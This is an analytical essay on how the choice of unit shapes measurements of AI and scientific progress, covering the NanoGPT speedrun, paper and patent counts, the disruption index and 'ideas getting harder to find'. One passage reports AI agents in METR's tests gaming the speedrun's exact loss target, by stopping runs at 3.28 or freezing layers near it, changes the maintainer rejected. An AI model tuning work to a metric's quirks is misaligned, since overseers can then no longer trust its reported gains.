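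On any bounded measure, models trained with less compute eventually catch up with those trained with more, because both approach the same limit. Validation loss has a floor, and accuracy can't exceed 100%. The logarithm of the error rate has no such limit. If answering a question takes T tokens and each token carries an independent chance of error, the probability of a right answer is e^(−LT), where L is now the reducible loss. When the error rate is small, it is about L × T, so halving it requires halving the reducible loss, which takes about 90 times the compute with the Chinchilla exponent.

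Suppose two models start with a 20% error rate. The frontier developer halves its model's error rate every year, and the low-budget developer halves its own model's every two years.

| Year | Frontier error rate | Cheap model's error rate | Gap in accuracy | Cheap error rate divided by frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 1 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 5% | 3.75 points | 4 |
| 8 | 0.08% | 1.25% | 1.2 points | 16 |

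The gap in accuracy between the cheap model and the more expensive one widens and then closes, but the gap in the logarithm of their error rates keeps growing at a constant rate indefinitely.

Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who would disagree about which column matters. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. This engineer would hardly notice the difference between the models after eight years. The other wants to hand over the longest task the AI can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. If each step fails independently, that length is inversely proportional to the error rate, so the frontier model can finish tasks 16 times as long at the same risk.

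The 90-fold figure is only rough because real errors are not independent. The main result doesn't depend on that figure, since it follows from one measure having a ceiling while the other keeps rising. But the result only describes the long run, which limits its practical use. A gap that must eventually close can widen for years first, and in a winner-takes-all contest the frontier developer still wins everything with a tiny lead. The result matters a good deal for policy, though, because restricting a rival's access to chips could keep the rival behind indefinitely if value follows the logarithm of the error rate, but would only delay it if value follows accuracy.

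### The NanoGPT speedrun

Researchers can also avoid the awkward units of loss by fixing a target loss and measuring the time it takes to reach it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, participants try to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target comes from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's 2024 replication of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. His training run took the equivalent of 45 minutes.

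In a note of April 2026, METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR used Claude to help sort the records by where their main idea came from:

- Imported ideas, which contributors took directly from a paper or software library, made training 6.7 times as fast.
- Adapted ideas, which changed existing work significantly, made it 3.0 times as fast.
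- Invented ideas, which originated in the speedrun, made it 1.6 times as fast.

The product of the three factors is roughly the total. On a logarithmic scale, imports accounted for over half of the progress and inventions for about a seventh. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

Muon, an early invention that changed how a model's parameters are adjusted during training, cut the speedrun record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. A later record cut the time by a larger proportion, 30%, essentially by switching to a newly released software library. Measured by speedrun time, the library switch was the larger advance, but Muon was probably the more valuable research. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two much larger Chinese models, later adopted it.

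Four of the 77 records list an AI agent alongside a human contributor. METR judged all four fairly shallow and based on imported or adapted ideas, but found them much like recent human records in this respect. One of the agents, Station, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the times before and after each record since January 2025. The four AI-credited records saved 1.9, 1.0, 0.4 and 1.2 seconds. They make up 5% of all records, about 1% of the total speed-up on a logarithmic scale, and less than 0.2% of the seconds saved. These shares differ mostly because people had already saved nearly all the seconds before the first AI-credited record. From that record to March 2026, the AI-credited records make up 9% of records, 6% of the speed-up and 6% of the seconds saved. The choice of unit matters much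 less over a short stretch of progress than over a long one.

### Seconds, percentages and records

A 1% gain saved 27 seconds when the speedrun record was 45 minutes, but less than one second when it was 1.43 minutes. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three Yale students took 0.6 seconds off the record in May 2026 after dozens of failed experiments. The same percentage improvement would have taken about 20 seconds off the 45-minute record.

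The contest's history therefore looks very different depending on the unit.

| Stretch | Records | Seconds saved | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 20 | 2,520 | 15-fold |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | 57 | 93 | 2.1-fold |
| Brunborg's record, October 2026 | 1 | 33 | 6-fold |

The first stretch lasted less than eight months and the second about fourteen. From the first to the second, records per month rose by about half, doublings of speed per month fell by a factor of about seven, and seconds saved per month fell by a factor of 50. Depending on the measure, research accelerated, slowed moderately or almost stopped.

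Brunborg's record, which cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, is an even better example. Brunborg calls it a larger improvement than all the others since 2025 combined. That is true in percentages, since it cut the time by 83.2% and the earlier records together cut it by 81.4%, but the earlier records saved 174 seconds and Brunborg's saved 33.

Percentages seem to be the most useful of these units, or better still logarithms, which can be added across successive improvements. Speedrun records are valuable for methods that people can use in larger training runs, not for the half minute saved in training a small 2019 model. Savings in those larger runs are proportional to their cost, so a method that saves 1% is worth $1 million on a $100 million run, whether it was found when the speedrun took 45 minutes or 1.43. Evidence on human effort also supports these units, since METR (2026) estimated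 in July that the labor behind each 1% gain had stayed roughly constant as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

A percentage can still mislead if its denominator is arbitrary. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* scores AI agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps. Each agent's score is the share of the gap between the starting point and the human record that it closes. The best agent, running Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap with a run of 2,726 steps. The published scores imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600, so the agent cut the number of steps by 17%. If people improve their record, the agent's score will fall even though its method is as good as before.

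### What carries over to larger models

The case for percentages assumes that a method which saves 1% in the speedrun also saves about 1% elsewhere. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's own description, reports that the organizers tried the October 2024 speedrun code on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times the usual size. Training this model to match GPT-2's performance on a benchmark cost $233, while Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the October 2024 code was about 3.5 times as fast as Karpathy's. The two tests had different targets, but most, though not all, of the gain seems to have carried over to the larger model.

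Frontier models are far larger than the models trained in the speedrun. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, agrees that some of the methods probably won't scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could also make small models worse and large ones better, in which case the speedrun would reject it. A contest at a fixed small size is poorly suited to discovering the kind of innovation that they found responsible for most of the historical gains.

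Later records also improve on earlier ones by so little that noise matters. Identical training runs end with slightly different losses, so contributors must provide enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that the average loss meets the target. Record times can change even when the method doesn't. In early 2025, new timing rules raised one record from 176 seconds to 179.8, and a software upgrade later cut the time by 2.4%, more than most research ideas of that period did. When METR tested AI agents on the speedrun, the apparent gains from two older models disappeared on re-running.

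Some gains exist only because the target loss is exactly 3.28. METR's agents tried stopping a run as soon as the loss reached the target, and freezing part of the network once the loss came within 0.001 of it. The contest's maintainer said these changes were too brittle to accept.

Brunborg's method is much more substantial but raises a similar question. While the chips train the network, the computer's otherwise idle processors build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in a collection of 37 billion tokens. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages from works such as *Moby-Dick*, which occur only a few times in the collection, the loss falls from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2. Most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary repeated phrases.

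The table is ingenious and does improve text prediction, but part of its advantage comes from text that the network has no time to train on in a few seconds. A frontier model trains for much longer on much more text, so it has probably learned many of the common phrases. It would be surprising if the same table made frontier training six times as fast.

Finally, much of the early progress came from catching up with existing research. The imported ideas, which gave a 6.7-fold gain, were new to the speedrun but not to AI research, and developers of frontier models could already use them. Without the imports, the 31-fold speed-up to March 2026 shrinks to between 4-fold and 5-fold, and with only the inventions it is 1.6-fold. A figure near the bottom of this range, plus some allowance for the work of adapting ideas, better estimates how fast the world's knowledge of training methods is growing.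 The full 31-fold figure better reflects how quickly a determined group can improve a neglected piece of code.

The smaller figure also has a problem, because the contest lists only successes. Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to build on. A record that combines ten known methods may therefore depend on years of research that isn't included in the contest's history.

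### How much easier is it to train GPT-2?

The speedrun started from an efficient replication of GPT-2, so its 31-fold gain excludes what people learned between 2019 and 2024. METR's April note reports two estimates of the total gain since the original GPT-2. Parker Whitfill estimates a 707-fold gain in wall-clock time, and Hans Gundlach estimates a gain of about 75-fold in cost.

The two agree that the number of operations needed for training falls by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or about 27 to 41 over seven years. Whitfill's total is much larger because it also includes ways of getting more operations per second out of the same chips, such as using less precise numbers and moving data more efficiently. These would have to contribute a further factor of about 20.

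Gundlach's figure is a ratio of costs, so it also depends on hardware prices at the start and end of the period. It happens to match the ratio of the cost of OpenAI's original training run (roughly $43,000) to that of Karpathy's 2024 replication at the same model size ($576). This kind of comparison includes the falling price of computing, which Whitfill excludes by holding the hardware fixed. The comparison doesn't cover the speedrun, most of which came later.

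The cost reduction is much larger when the comparison extends to January 2026. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), reported beating the original GPT-2's score on a collection of 22 tests for about $73, a 600-fold reduction in cost. The new run was 55 times as fast as the original (3.04 hours instead of 168), and the rest of the saving came from hardware that cost about a tenth as much per hour.

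Dollars are the right unit for someone paying for the training run, but they combine the work of AI researchers with that of chip designers. Counting operations separates the two but leaves out some of the researchers' work. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping chips fully busy takes a lot of effort as they get faster and developers connect more of them together. If a laboratory uses 40% of its chips' capacity one year and 40% of much faster chips' capacity the next, this effort adds nothing to its measured algorithmic progress, even though the laboratory would have got much less out of the new chips without it.

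## Counting papers, citations, patents and discoveries

Speedrun times exist only because the contestants agreed on a number to improve. Most fields have no such number, so people who want to measure their output count results instead. Scientometrics, the quantitative study of science, counts papers, citations, patents and distinct concepts, and has an index of how far new work departs from earlier work. These measures cover far more of science than speedruns do, but they measure impact very indirectly, and AI has made some of them much easier to inflate.

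### Papers and concepts

The simplest measure is the number of published papers. Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, found that the annual number of papers doubles about every 12 years in astronomy, 16 in physics and 19 in biomedicine. Paper counts can be added together and have no maximum, so they pass two of the four tests for a good unit. They fail the other two badly, because papers differ enormously in value and a researcher can turn one result into three papers.

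Milojević measured the range of topics that papers cover. She split article titles into phrases of up to three words, such as "scanning tunneling microscopy", and dropped general words like "study" and "method". She then counted the distinct phrases in each set of 10,000 phrases, or about 3,000 articles. While the number of papers grew a hundredfold to a thousandfold, this count grew only by a factor of a few. During the Second World War, American physics journals published a fifth as many papers as before, but the papers covered as many topics.

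Milojević concludes that the number of papers grows exponentially while the territory of science expands roughly linearly. Part of this contrast comes from the method, which counts the different phrases in a quota of 10,000. That count can't exceed 10,000, so it could not have kept growing exponentially whatever happened in science. It measures how varied a sample of the literature is, not the number of ideas in the whole literature.

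Variety doesn't measure value either. Physics papers by teams of more than 100 authors show only 35% as much variety as papers by small teams, yet teams of that size discovered the Higgs boson.

### A few results carry most of the value

Suppose that a field publishes 100 papers a year, and that someone can put a value on each of them.

| Kind of paper | Number | Value of each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
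| Breakthrough | 1 | 900 | 900 |
| Useful | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| Minor | 90 | 0.1 | 9 |

The year's work is worth 999. If a writing tool lets the field publish another 100 minor papers, the count doubles to 200, but the total value rises only 1%, to 1,009. If the tool had instead doubled the number of papers of every kind, the count would still be 200, but the value would have doubled too. A paper count therefore tracks value only while the mix of papers stays the same. Any technology that makes minor papers easier to produce without making breakthroughs easier changes the mix.

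Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. Heavy tails also make it hard to see a real change. If each paper has a 1% chance of being a breakthrough, a field with 200 papers will produce no more breakthroughs than a field with 100 about 39% of the time. Counting only breakthroughs solves the problem of minor papers, but may need many years of data to show that research has sped up.

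Citations are the usual way to give better papers more weight, and they are spread very unevenly across papers. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Among those that used AI methods, the most cited 22% received 80% of the citations.

But a citation is not a fixed unit, because the total number of citations keeps growing. If a field publishes twice as many papers and each has a reference list 50% longer, it produces three times as many citations. A paper with 30 citations today may have had less influence than one with 15 a generation ago. Researchers can correct for this by comparing each paper with others from the same year, but that removes any overall rise in quality along with the inflation. The corrected figure is therefore useful for ranking papers within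 a year, but not for measuring whether research progressed more in one year than in another.

### What investors think a patent is worth

Economists have a similar problem with patents. They often weight each patent by the number of later patents that cite it, but a highly cited patent may be worthless to its owner. In 2001, IBM obtained a patent for a system that lets airline passengers reserve a place in the toilet queue. The patent received 21 citations, which put it in the top fifth for its year, but IBM later let it lapse rather than pay the renewal fee.

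The example comes from Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, who used the stock market to value about 1.8 million American patents in dollars. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the return on a company's shares over the three days from the announcement of its patent, and subtract the return on the market as a whole.
2. Estimate how much of this is due to the patent. Prices are only slightly more volatile when companies receive patents than at other times, so the method treats nearly all of the movement as noise.
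3. Multiply the remaining gain by the company's market value, and divide by the number of patents it received that day.
4. Divide by 0.44. Investors already expected the application to succeed with a probability of about 56%, so the price moves by only the other 44% of the patent's value.

If the second step attributes a 0.3% gain to a single patent and the company is worth $1 billion, the patent is worth $3 million / 0.44, or about $6.8 million.

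The mean value of a patent was $10.4 million in 1982 dollars, but the median was $3.2 million. The published percentiles imply that the most valuable tenth of patents hold at least 37% of the total value, and that the bottom half hold at most 9%. Duplicating the bottom half would therefore raise the patent count by 50% but the total value by less than a tenth.

Dollars are a much better unit than patents or citations for measuring gains to shareholders. They may not measure society's gain, since a patent can be valuable because it keeps competitors out. Kogan and colleagues found that companies grew 2.5% to 4.6% more over five years after a one-standard-deviation rise in the value of their own patents, and 2.7% to 5.1% less after a similar rise in the value of their competitors' patents. Adding up the values of all patents therefore counts some gains that one company took from another.

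The method is also weak at distinguishing between individual inventions. From the 1st to the 99th percentile, the gain attributed to a patent varies only about tenfold as a share of the company's market value (0.11% to 1.07%), but about 12,000-fold in dollars ($10,000 to $121 million). Most of the spread in dollar values must therefore come from the size of the company and the number of patents it received on the same day. If a company receives 50 patents in one day, all 50 get the same value.

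### The disruption index

The best-known attempt to measure breakthroughs ignores both money and the number of citations, and looks at what else the citing papers cite. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later papers should cite it without citing its sources. The disruption index, or CD index, is:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

- F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
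- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

With 10 papers of the first kind and 5 of each of the others, the index is (10 − 5) / 20 = 0.25. It ranges from −1, for work that consolidates earlier work, to 1, for work that replaces it. Researchers usually calculate it over the first five years after publication. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper, which used established theorems to develop a method for calculating electronic structure, scores −0.22, although both papers describe work that won a Nobel Prize.

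The index is flawed as a measure of impact because it is a ratio. A paper with counts of 1,000, 500 and 500 scores 0.25, the same as a paper with counts of 10, 5 and 5. A paper with no references scores the maximum of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, which is higher than the score of the double helix paper.

Park, Leahey and Funk calculated the index for about 25 million papers in *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021, published in *Nature* in 2023). Between 1945 and 2010, the average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The average for patents fell similarly from 1980 onward. They also found fewer new word combinations in titles. The study became standard evidence that science is slowing down.

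Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the decline in disruptiveness to papers recorded as having no references. The data included 972,161 papers with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1, which a plotting bug had hidden from the charts. In a similar public database, 97% of such papers had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues checked 100 of these at random and found that 93 did have references that the database had missed. These errors were more common for older papers. Without the papers that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared.

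Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that a fifth of the works they could match in the critics' public database weren't research. The database included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several *Captain Underpants* books, which, unsurprisingly, have no references. They also ran the critics' statistical model, which treats papers without references separately, on the original data. The index still fell by 0.082, and the decline was highly statistically significant.

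Nature published both sides in August 2026. By then the critics' paper had a milder title, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*, according to Holst's university (VUB, 2026). That seems about right, since the fall of 0.082 is real but much smaller than the falls of 0.36 and 0.48 in the original charts. Park and colleagues call it large because it nearly equals the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). But a scale from −1 to 1 on which those two papers differ by only 0.09 isn't a good measure of importance.

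Some of the remaining decline may come from the growth of science. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that the index falls automatically as the number of papers and citations grows. According to The Economist, their reanalysis of the data found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. But *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of more than 60 studies, includes declines found with text as well as with citations. Many of these studies use the same few databases, so their results are not all independent.

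Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed almost constant while the number of other papers grew. This is their most useful finding for anyone interested in the total output of science. In the example with 100 papers, the extra minor papers halve the average but don't reduce the total. The average can therefore fall even if breakthroughs are as frequent as ever, although each one may take more researchers to produce.

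### AI and the price of a paper

Large language models reduce the work of writing a paper, whether or not they improve the research in it. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before journals review them. They trained a detector on abstracts from before ChatGPT and on an OpenAI model's rewrites of them, then compared scientists' output before and after their first machine-assisted abstract. Output rose by 36% on arXiv, the main repository for physics, mathematics and computer science, by 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and by 60% on SSRN (social science).

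The largest gains, up to 89%, went to scientists with Asian names, many of whom presumably write in English as a second language. This suggests that much of the effect comes from faster writing.

Polished writing also stopped being a sign of good work. Papers written without AI were more likely to get into a journal or conference if their prose was more complex, while AI-assisted papers were less likely to. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same pattern in reviewers' scores at a large machine-learning conference.

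The figures don't show that AI caused the whole increase. A scientist counts as a user from the first paper that triggers the detector, and someone in a productive period writes more papers that could trigger it. The data also end in June 2024, so they provide little evidence about current models.

Hao and colleagues report a much bigger difference. Scientists who use AI in their research publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't and receive 4.84 times as many citations. "AI" mostly means older techniques for analyzing data, such as image-recognition networks, rather than chatbots. The study compares different people, so it can't establish how much of the advantage is due to AI, although the advantage remains among scientists with similar early careers.

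The same study suggests that adding up individual gains would overstate the benefit to science as a whole. Papers that use AI cover a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the same number of other papers, and the papers that cite them engage with each other 22% less. Scientists seem to crowd into topics with plenty of data and sometimes duplicate each other's work. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more positive, finding that papers using AI are more novel as well as more cited, though this depends heavily on how researchers use it. Both results could be true, since papers can each combine ideas in a new way and still address the same questions.

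If so many scientists are writing more, the total number of papers should be rising sharply. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked for this increase in arXiv's records and in the full text of about 70,000 papers. The artificial intelligence category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but other categories had accelerated only slightly and recently. Papers didn't contain more theorems, figures or tables than before.

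In Brand's data, the growth in researchers' output also depends on how coauthored papers are counted. Researchers who were already on arXiv before 2020 now have their names on clearly more papers each year, but their output is flat when Brand divides the credit for each paper among its authors. For example, if two researchers write two papers each and put both names on all four, each has four papers instead of two, but the field still has only four. Kusumegi and colleagues also counted the papers that each author submitted, so larger teams might explain some of the gain they measured.

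Brand also tested quality by having OpenAI's GPT-5.4 check 4,800 proofs from theoretical papers. The share of proofs with errors that AI can catch seems to have risen in 2025, though it should have fallen if authors were using AI to check their work. Some of the new errors were simple algebra. Brand suspects that most scientists had not yet made AI part of their work, and that their limited attention, the pace of physical experiments and the price of the best models were holding research back.

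### METR's survey of discoveries

Two months later, on August 14, 2026, METR published *How much has discovery accelerated?*, which collects long-running public records of discoveries and looks for a change of slope around January 2026. Researchers submitted 377 combinatorics papers to arXiv in January, about the monthly average for 2025, and 743 in July. Most of this increase came too late to appear in Brand's analysis. METR adds that submissions clearly can't serve as an index of discoveries.

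The sharpest rise was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break into a system. The last column below shows each partial count for 2026 as an annual rate.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026, up to | Annual rate relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (file transfer) | 9 | 36, June 24 | 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39, August 5 | 11 times |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342, August 4 | 2.8 times |
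| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927, August 11 | 2.5 times |

METR finds that serious flaws have generally grown more slowly than the total, as one would expect if AI were turning up trivial ones. In cURL, however, flaws rated above "low" rose from 2 to 14, faster than the total. Only 3 of those 14 show any sign that AI found them. At Microsoft, 1.3% of this year's flaws show such a sign, although the total is growing two and a half times as fast as last year. Either many people use AI without crediting it, or something else, such as more spending on security, explains a good part of the rise.

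METR cites the security company VulnCheck, which found that 45% more vulnerabilities became public in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more were known to have been exploited. The second figure is a poor measure of the extra discoveries' impact, because finding a flaw is valuable mostly for the attacks it prevents. If defenders find 1,000 dangerous flaws and fix them all in time, none will appear on a list of exploited ones. Slow growth in exploitation could mean that the new flaws are harmless, that the fixes are working, or that attackers need more time, since they often exploit a flaw months or years after it becomes public.

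For mathematics, METR used lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance, so that nobody could choose problems to suit the results. By August 2026, AI had helped to solve three of these problems, including the Jacobian conjecture from Stephen Smale's 1998 list. METR calls this weak evidence of acceleration, and Ben Green's list of 100 problems supports that assessment. Thirteen of them were solved between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. Three more were at least partly solved by mid-August 2026, two of them with credited help from AI. At the earlier rate, the chance of three or more solutions in so short a time would be about 11%. The hundreds of problems left by Paul Erdős would give better statistics, but their records often don't show when someone found a solution.

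METR also followed seven public records of optimization, where people try to make a program faster, stronger or smaller. Progress did not clearly speed up in any of them. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster. Gurobi's software for solving planning and scheduling problems became 13.1% faster in its 2024 release and 0.6% faster in 2025. The record for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia had not improved since October 2023.

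The choice of unit affects these records too. Elo points measure log-odds, so a steady gain of 50 points a year multiplies Stockfish's odds against a given opponent by about 1.33 every year. METR's conclusion that Stockfish isn't accelerating is true in Elo, the customary unit, but not in odds.

The record for matrix multiplication is harder to defend as a measure of progress. It tracks an exponent that describes how the number of operations grows with matrix size when the matrices are enormous, and that exponent has fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system AlphaEvolve had sped up a matrix multiplication routine by 23%, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. That speedup is worth a lot of money, but it doesn't change the exponent.

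### Spending, secrecy and easy checking

METR finds the flat optimization records puzzling, because AI does well at individual problems of this kind. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported new records on all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial cost. METR offers four possible explanations for the difference between fields: how much people spend on AI, how hard the work is for AI, how much people disclose, and how good the records are.

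Counts of discoveries are hard to interpret without knowing how much people spent on the search. In April, Anthropic announced that it would donate up to $100 million in access to its Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. If people spend ten times as much on the search and find eight times as many flaws, each dollar finds fewer flaws than before. METR's series contain no spending figures, so they can show that discoveries are arriving faster but not that discovery has become easier.

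Secrecy could distort the comparison even more, because the incentives differ. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software normally has to tell its developers, and the fix becomes public, whereas a company that finds a cheaper way to train its models has a strong incentive to keep it secret. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 had helped to make generating text more than 15% more efficient, but that announcement adds nothing to a public record. Anthropic also limits how much its public Fable 5 model helps with developing frontier models, so outsiders can't simply use it to catch up. METR considers it quite plausible that companies are discovering such methods at an increasing rate and not disclosing them. Public records are therefore least informative about AI research, the field whose pace people most want to know.

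AI agents collected and analyzed the survey's data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain after its checks. The survey could also include only fields with a numerical measure of progress. Like the subjects that dominate Epoch AI's indices, these tend to be fields where results are easy to check, so the survey could overstate the acceleration of science in general while understating what happens inside the companies. One of its seven optimization records, the NanoGPT speedrun, has already changed. METR judged it unclear in August, and its sixfold improvement came in October.

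### Famous problems since August

The mathematical evidence has become much stronger. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven problems and offered $1 million for each. When METR published its survey, mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture, and METR considered the list too sparse to be useful. OpenAI then released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on November 20. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

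The jump from one solution in 26 years to two in about three months is far bigger than any in the August survey. If solutions arrived at random at the old rate, the chance of two in three months would be about 1 in 20,000. The old rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single solution, but even if the true rate were five times as high, the chance would be only about 1 in 900.

Mathematics as a whole may not have accelerated as much. Famous problems attract effort and money because they are famous, so progress on them may be faster than on ordinary ones. The lists also overlap. The Riemann hypothesis is on Hilbert's list, Smale's list and the Clay Institute's, so one proof can count three times.

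The measured size of Alpöge's result depends on the unit. It adds nothing to a count of papers, because Alpöge published no conventional paper, but it adds one to a count of solved problems. It also adds 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

Independent mathematicians have run the code through several proof-checkers, and it passed. Anyone who assumed the hypothesis to prove something else can now drop the assumption. People who hoped to learn why it is true have gained much less so far. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

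## Whether ideas are getting harder to find, and in which unit

Because counts of discoveries leave out the effort behind them, economists who study long-run growth divide a field's output by the number of people working on it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, did this for several industries and for the United States as a whole. They found research effort rising substantially and research productivity falling sharply nearly everywhere. They define research productivity as:

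research productivity = growth rate of output / effective number of researchers

If 1,000 researchers raise crop yields by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 4,000 to get the same 2%, research productivity has fallen by three quarters.

Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of effective researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the going wage of highly educated workers. A company that spends $100 million when such workers earn $50,000 has 2,000 effective researchers. If it later spends $1 billion and the wage has doubled, it has 10,000, so its spending has grown tenfold but its effective researchers only fivefold. Unlike in a headcount, someone who earns double the going wage counts as two researchers.

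The study covers four main cases:

- **Computer chips.** Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping this up takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.
- **Crops.** Yields kept rising (by 16% between 1973 and 1982, for example), but research effort rose much faster.
- **Medicine.** Output is the years of life that people gain as fewer die of a disease. For heart disease and various cancers, research productivity fell by factors of between 1.2 and 25.3.
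- **The US economy.** Output is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain. Research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. To keep growing at the same rate, the country has to double its research every 13 years.

The last case matters most for the general question. Any single technology eventually runs out of easy improvements, but Bloom accepts that new fields might appear quickly enough to make up for it. Only a measure of the whole economy can show whether they do.

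Machine learning may follow the same pattern. In the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Clancy describes a 2020 thesis by Tamay Besiroglu that compared progress on benchmarks with the number of people publishing papers. Progress did not visibly speed up as the number of researchers grew, though benchmark saturation may partly explain this.

### Moore's law, worked both ways

Dividing a percentage growth rate by the number of researchers treats every doubling as the same amount of output, so going from 3,500 transistors to 7,000 counts for as much as going from one billion to two billion. One could also count the transistors added each year. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues did both calculations for 1971 to 2014 in their September 2021 essay, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*.

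| Unit of output | Output per year, 2014 relative to 1971 | Researchers, 2014 relative to 1971 | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage growth | the same | 18 times | fell 18-fold |
| Transistors added | about 1.16 million times | 18 times | rose about 64,000-fold |

Both rows cover the same chips and the same researchers. A unit between the two makes productivity constant. If each idea adds a fixed amount to roughly the fifth root of the transistor count, then 18 times as many researchers produced about 18 times as much.

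Engineers could, in principle, work out whether an idea adds a percentage or a fixed number of transistors to a chip. A design that needs 10% fewer components per transistor fits 11% more transistors on a chip, however many there were before. A thinner alloy on one side of each transistor might instead add a fixed number. But this analysis would not show how much the added transistors are worth.

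The problem also arises at ordinary growth rates. Guzey and colleagues imagine that the number of wheat researchers stays constant between 1970 and 2010, while yields start at 100 bushels an acre and grow by 3% a year, slowing gradually to 2%. Research productivity falls by a third if measured by percentage growth, but rises by 80% if measured in bushels, because the annual gain increases from 3 to 5.4 bushels an acre.

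Bloom and colleagues wrote that ideas are hard to measure, that their definition was a convenient one, and that a more accurate title might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" For medicine, they departed from this definition and measured years of life gained, because life expectancy tends to rise by steady amounts rather than steady percentages.

Guzey and colleagues object that choosing the unit to fit the series makes the conclusion nearly automatic. Annual output comes out roughly constant if it is measured in percentages when a series grows exponentially and in absolute amounts when it grows linearly. Productivity, or output per researcher, then falls simply because the number of researchers rises. Guzey and colleagues also point out that Bloom and colleagues used percentages for crop yields, even though those grew linearly.

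In their reply, which the critics published with the essay, Bloom and colleagues said that ideas have no natural unit and that they care about exponential growth because it underlies rising living standards. Cases of linear growth strengthen their argument, because if linear growth requires exponentially more research, exponential growth requires even more. This is right, and it answers the objection for exponential growth. But it doesn't show that good ideas have become rarer, which is what most readers take from the title.

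For income, at least, well-being gives a reason to use percentages beyond convenience. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, an early comment on the study, asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark, but also noted that innovations now add less to people's well-being because people are so much richer. If going from $10,000 to $20,000 a year improves a life as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000, percentage growth, unlike dollar growth, scales linearly with well-being. Dollars are the better unit for measuring how much more a country can produce.

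### Growth in a straight line

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that TFP grows by a steady amount each year, rather than by a steady percentage as growth theory usually assumes. If US TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since. That was 2.45% growth at the start, but after 40 years TFP had roughly doubled, so the same increase was growth of only 1.2%.

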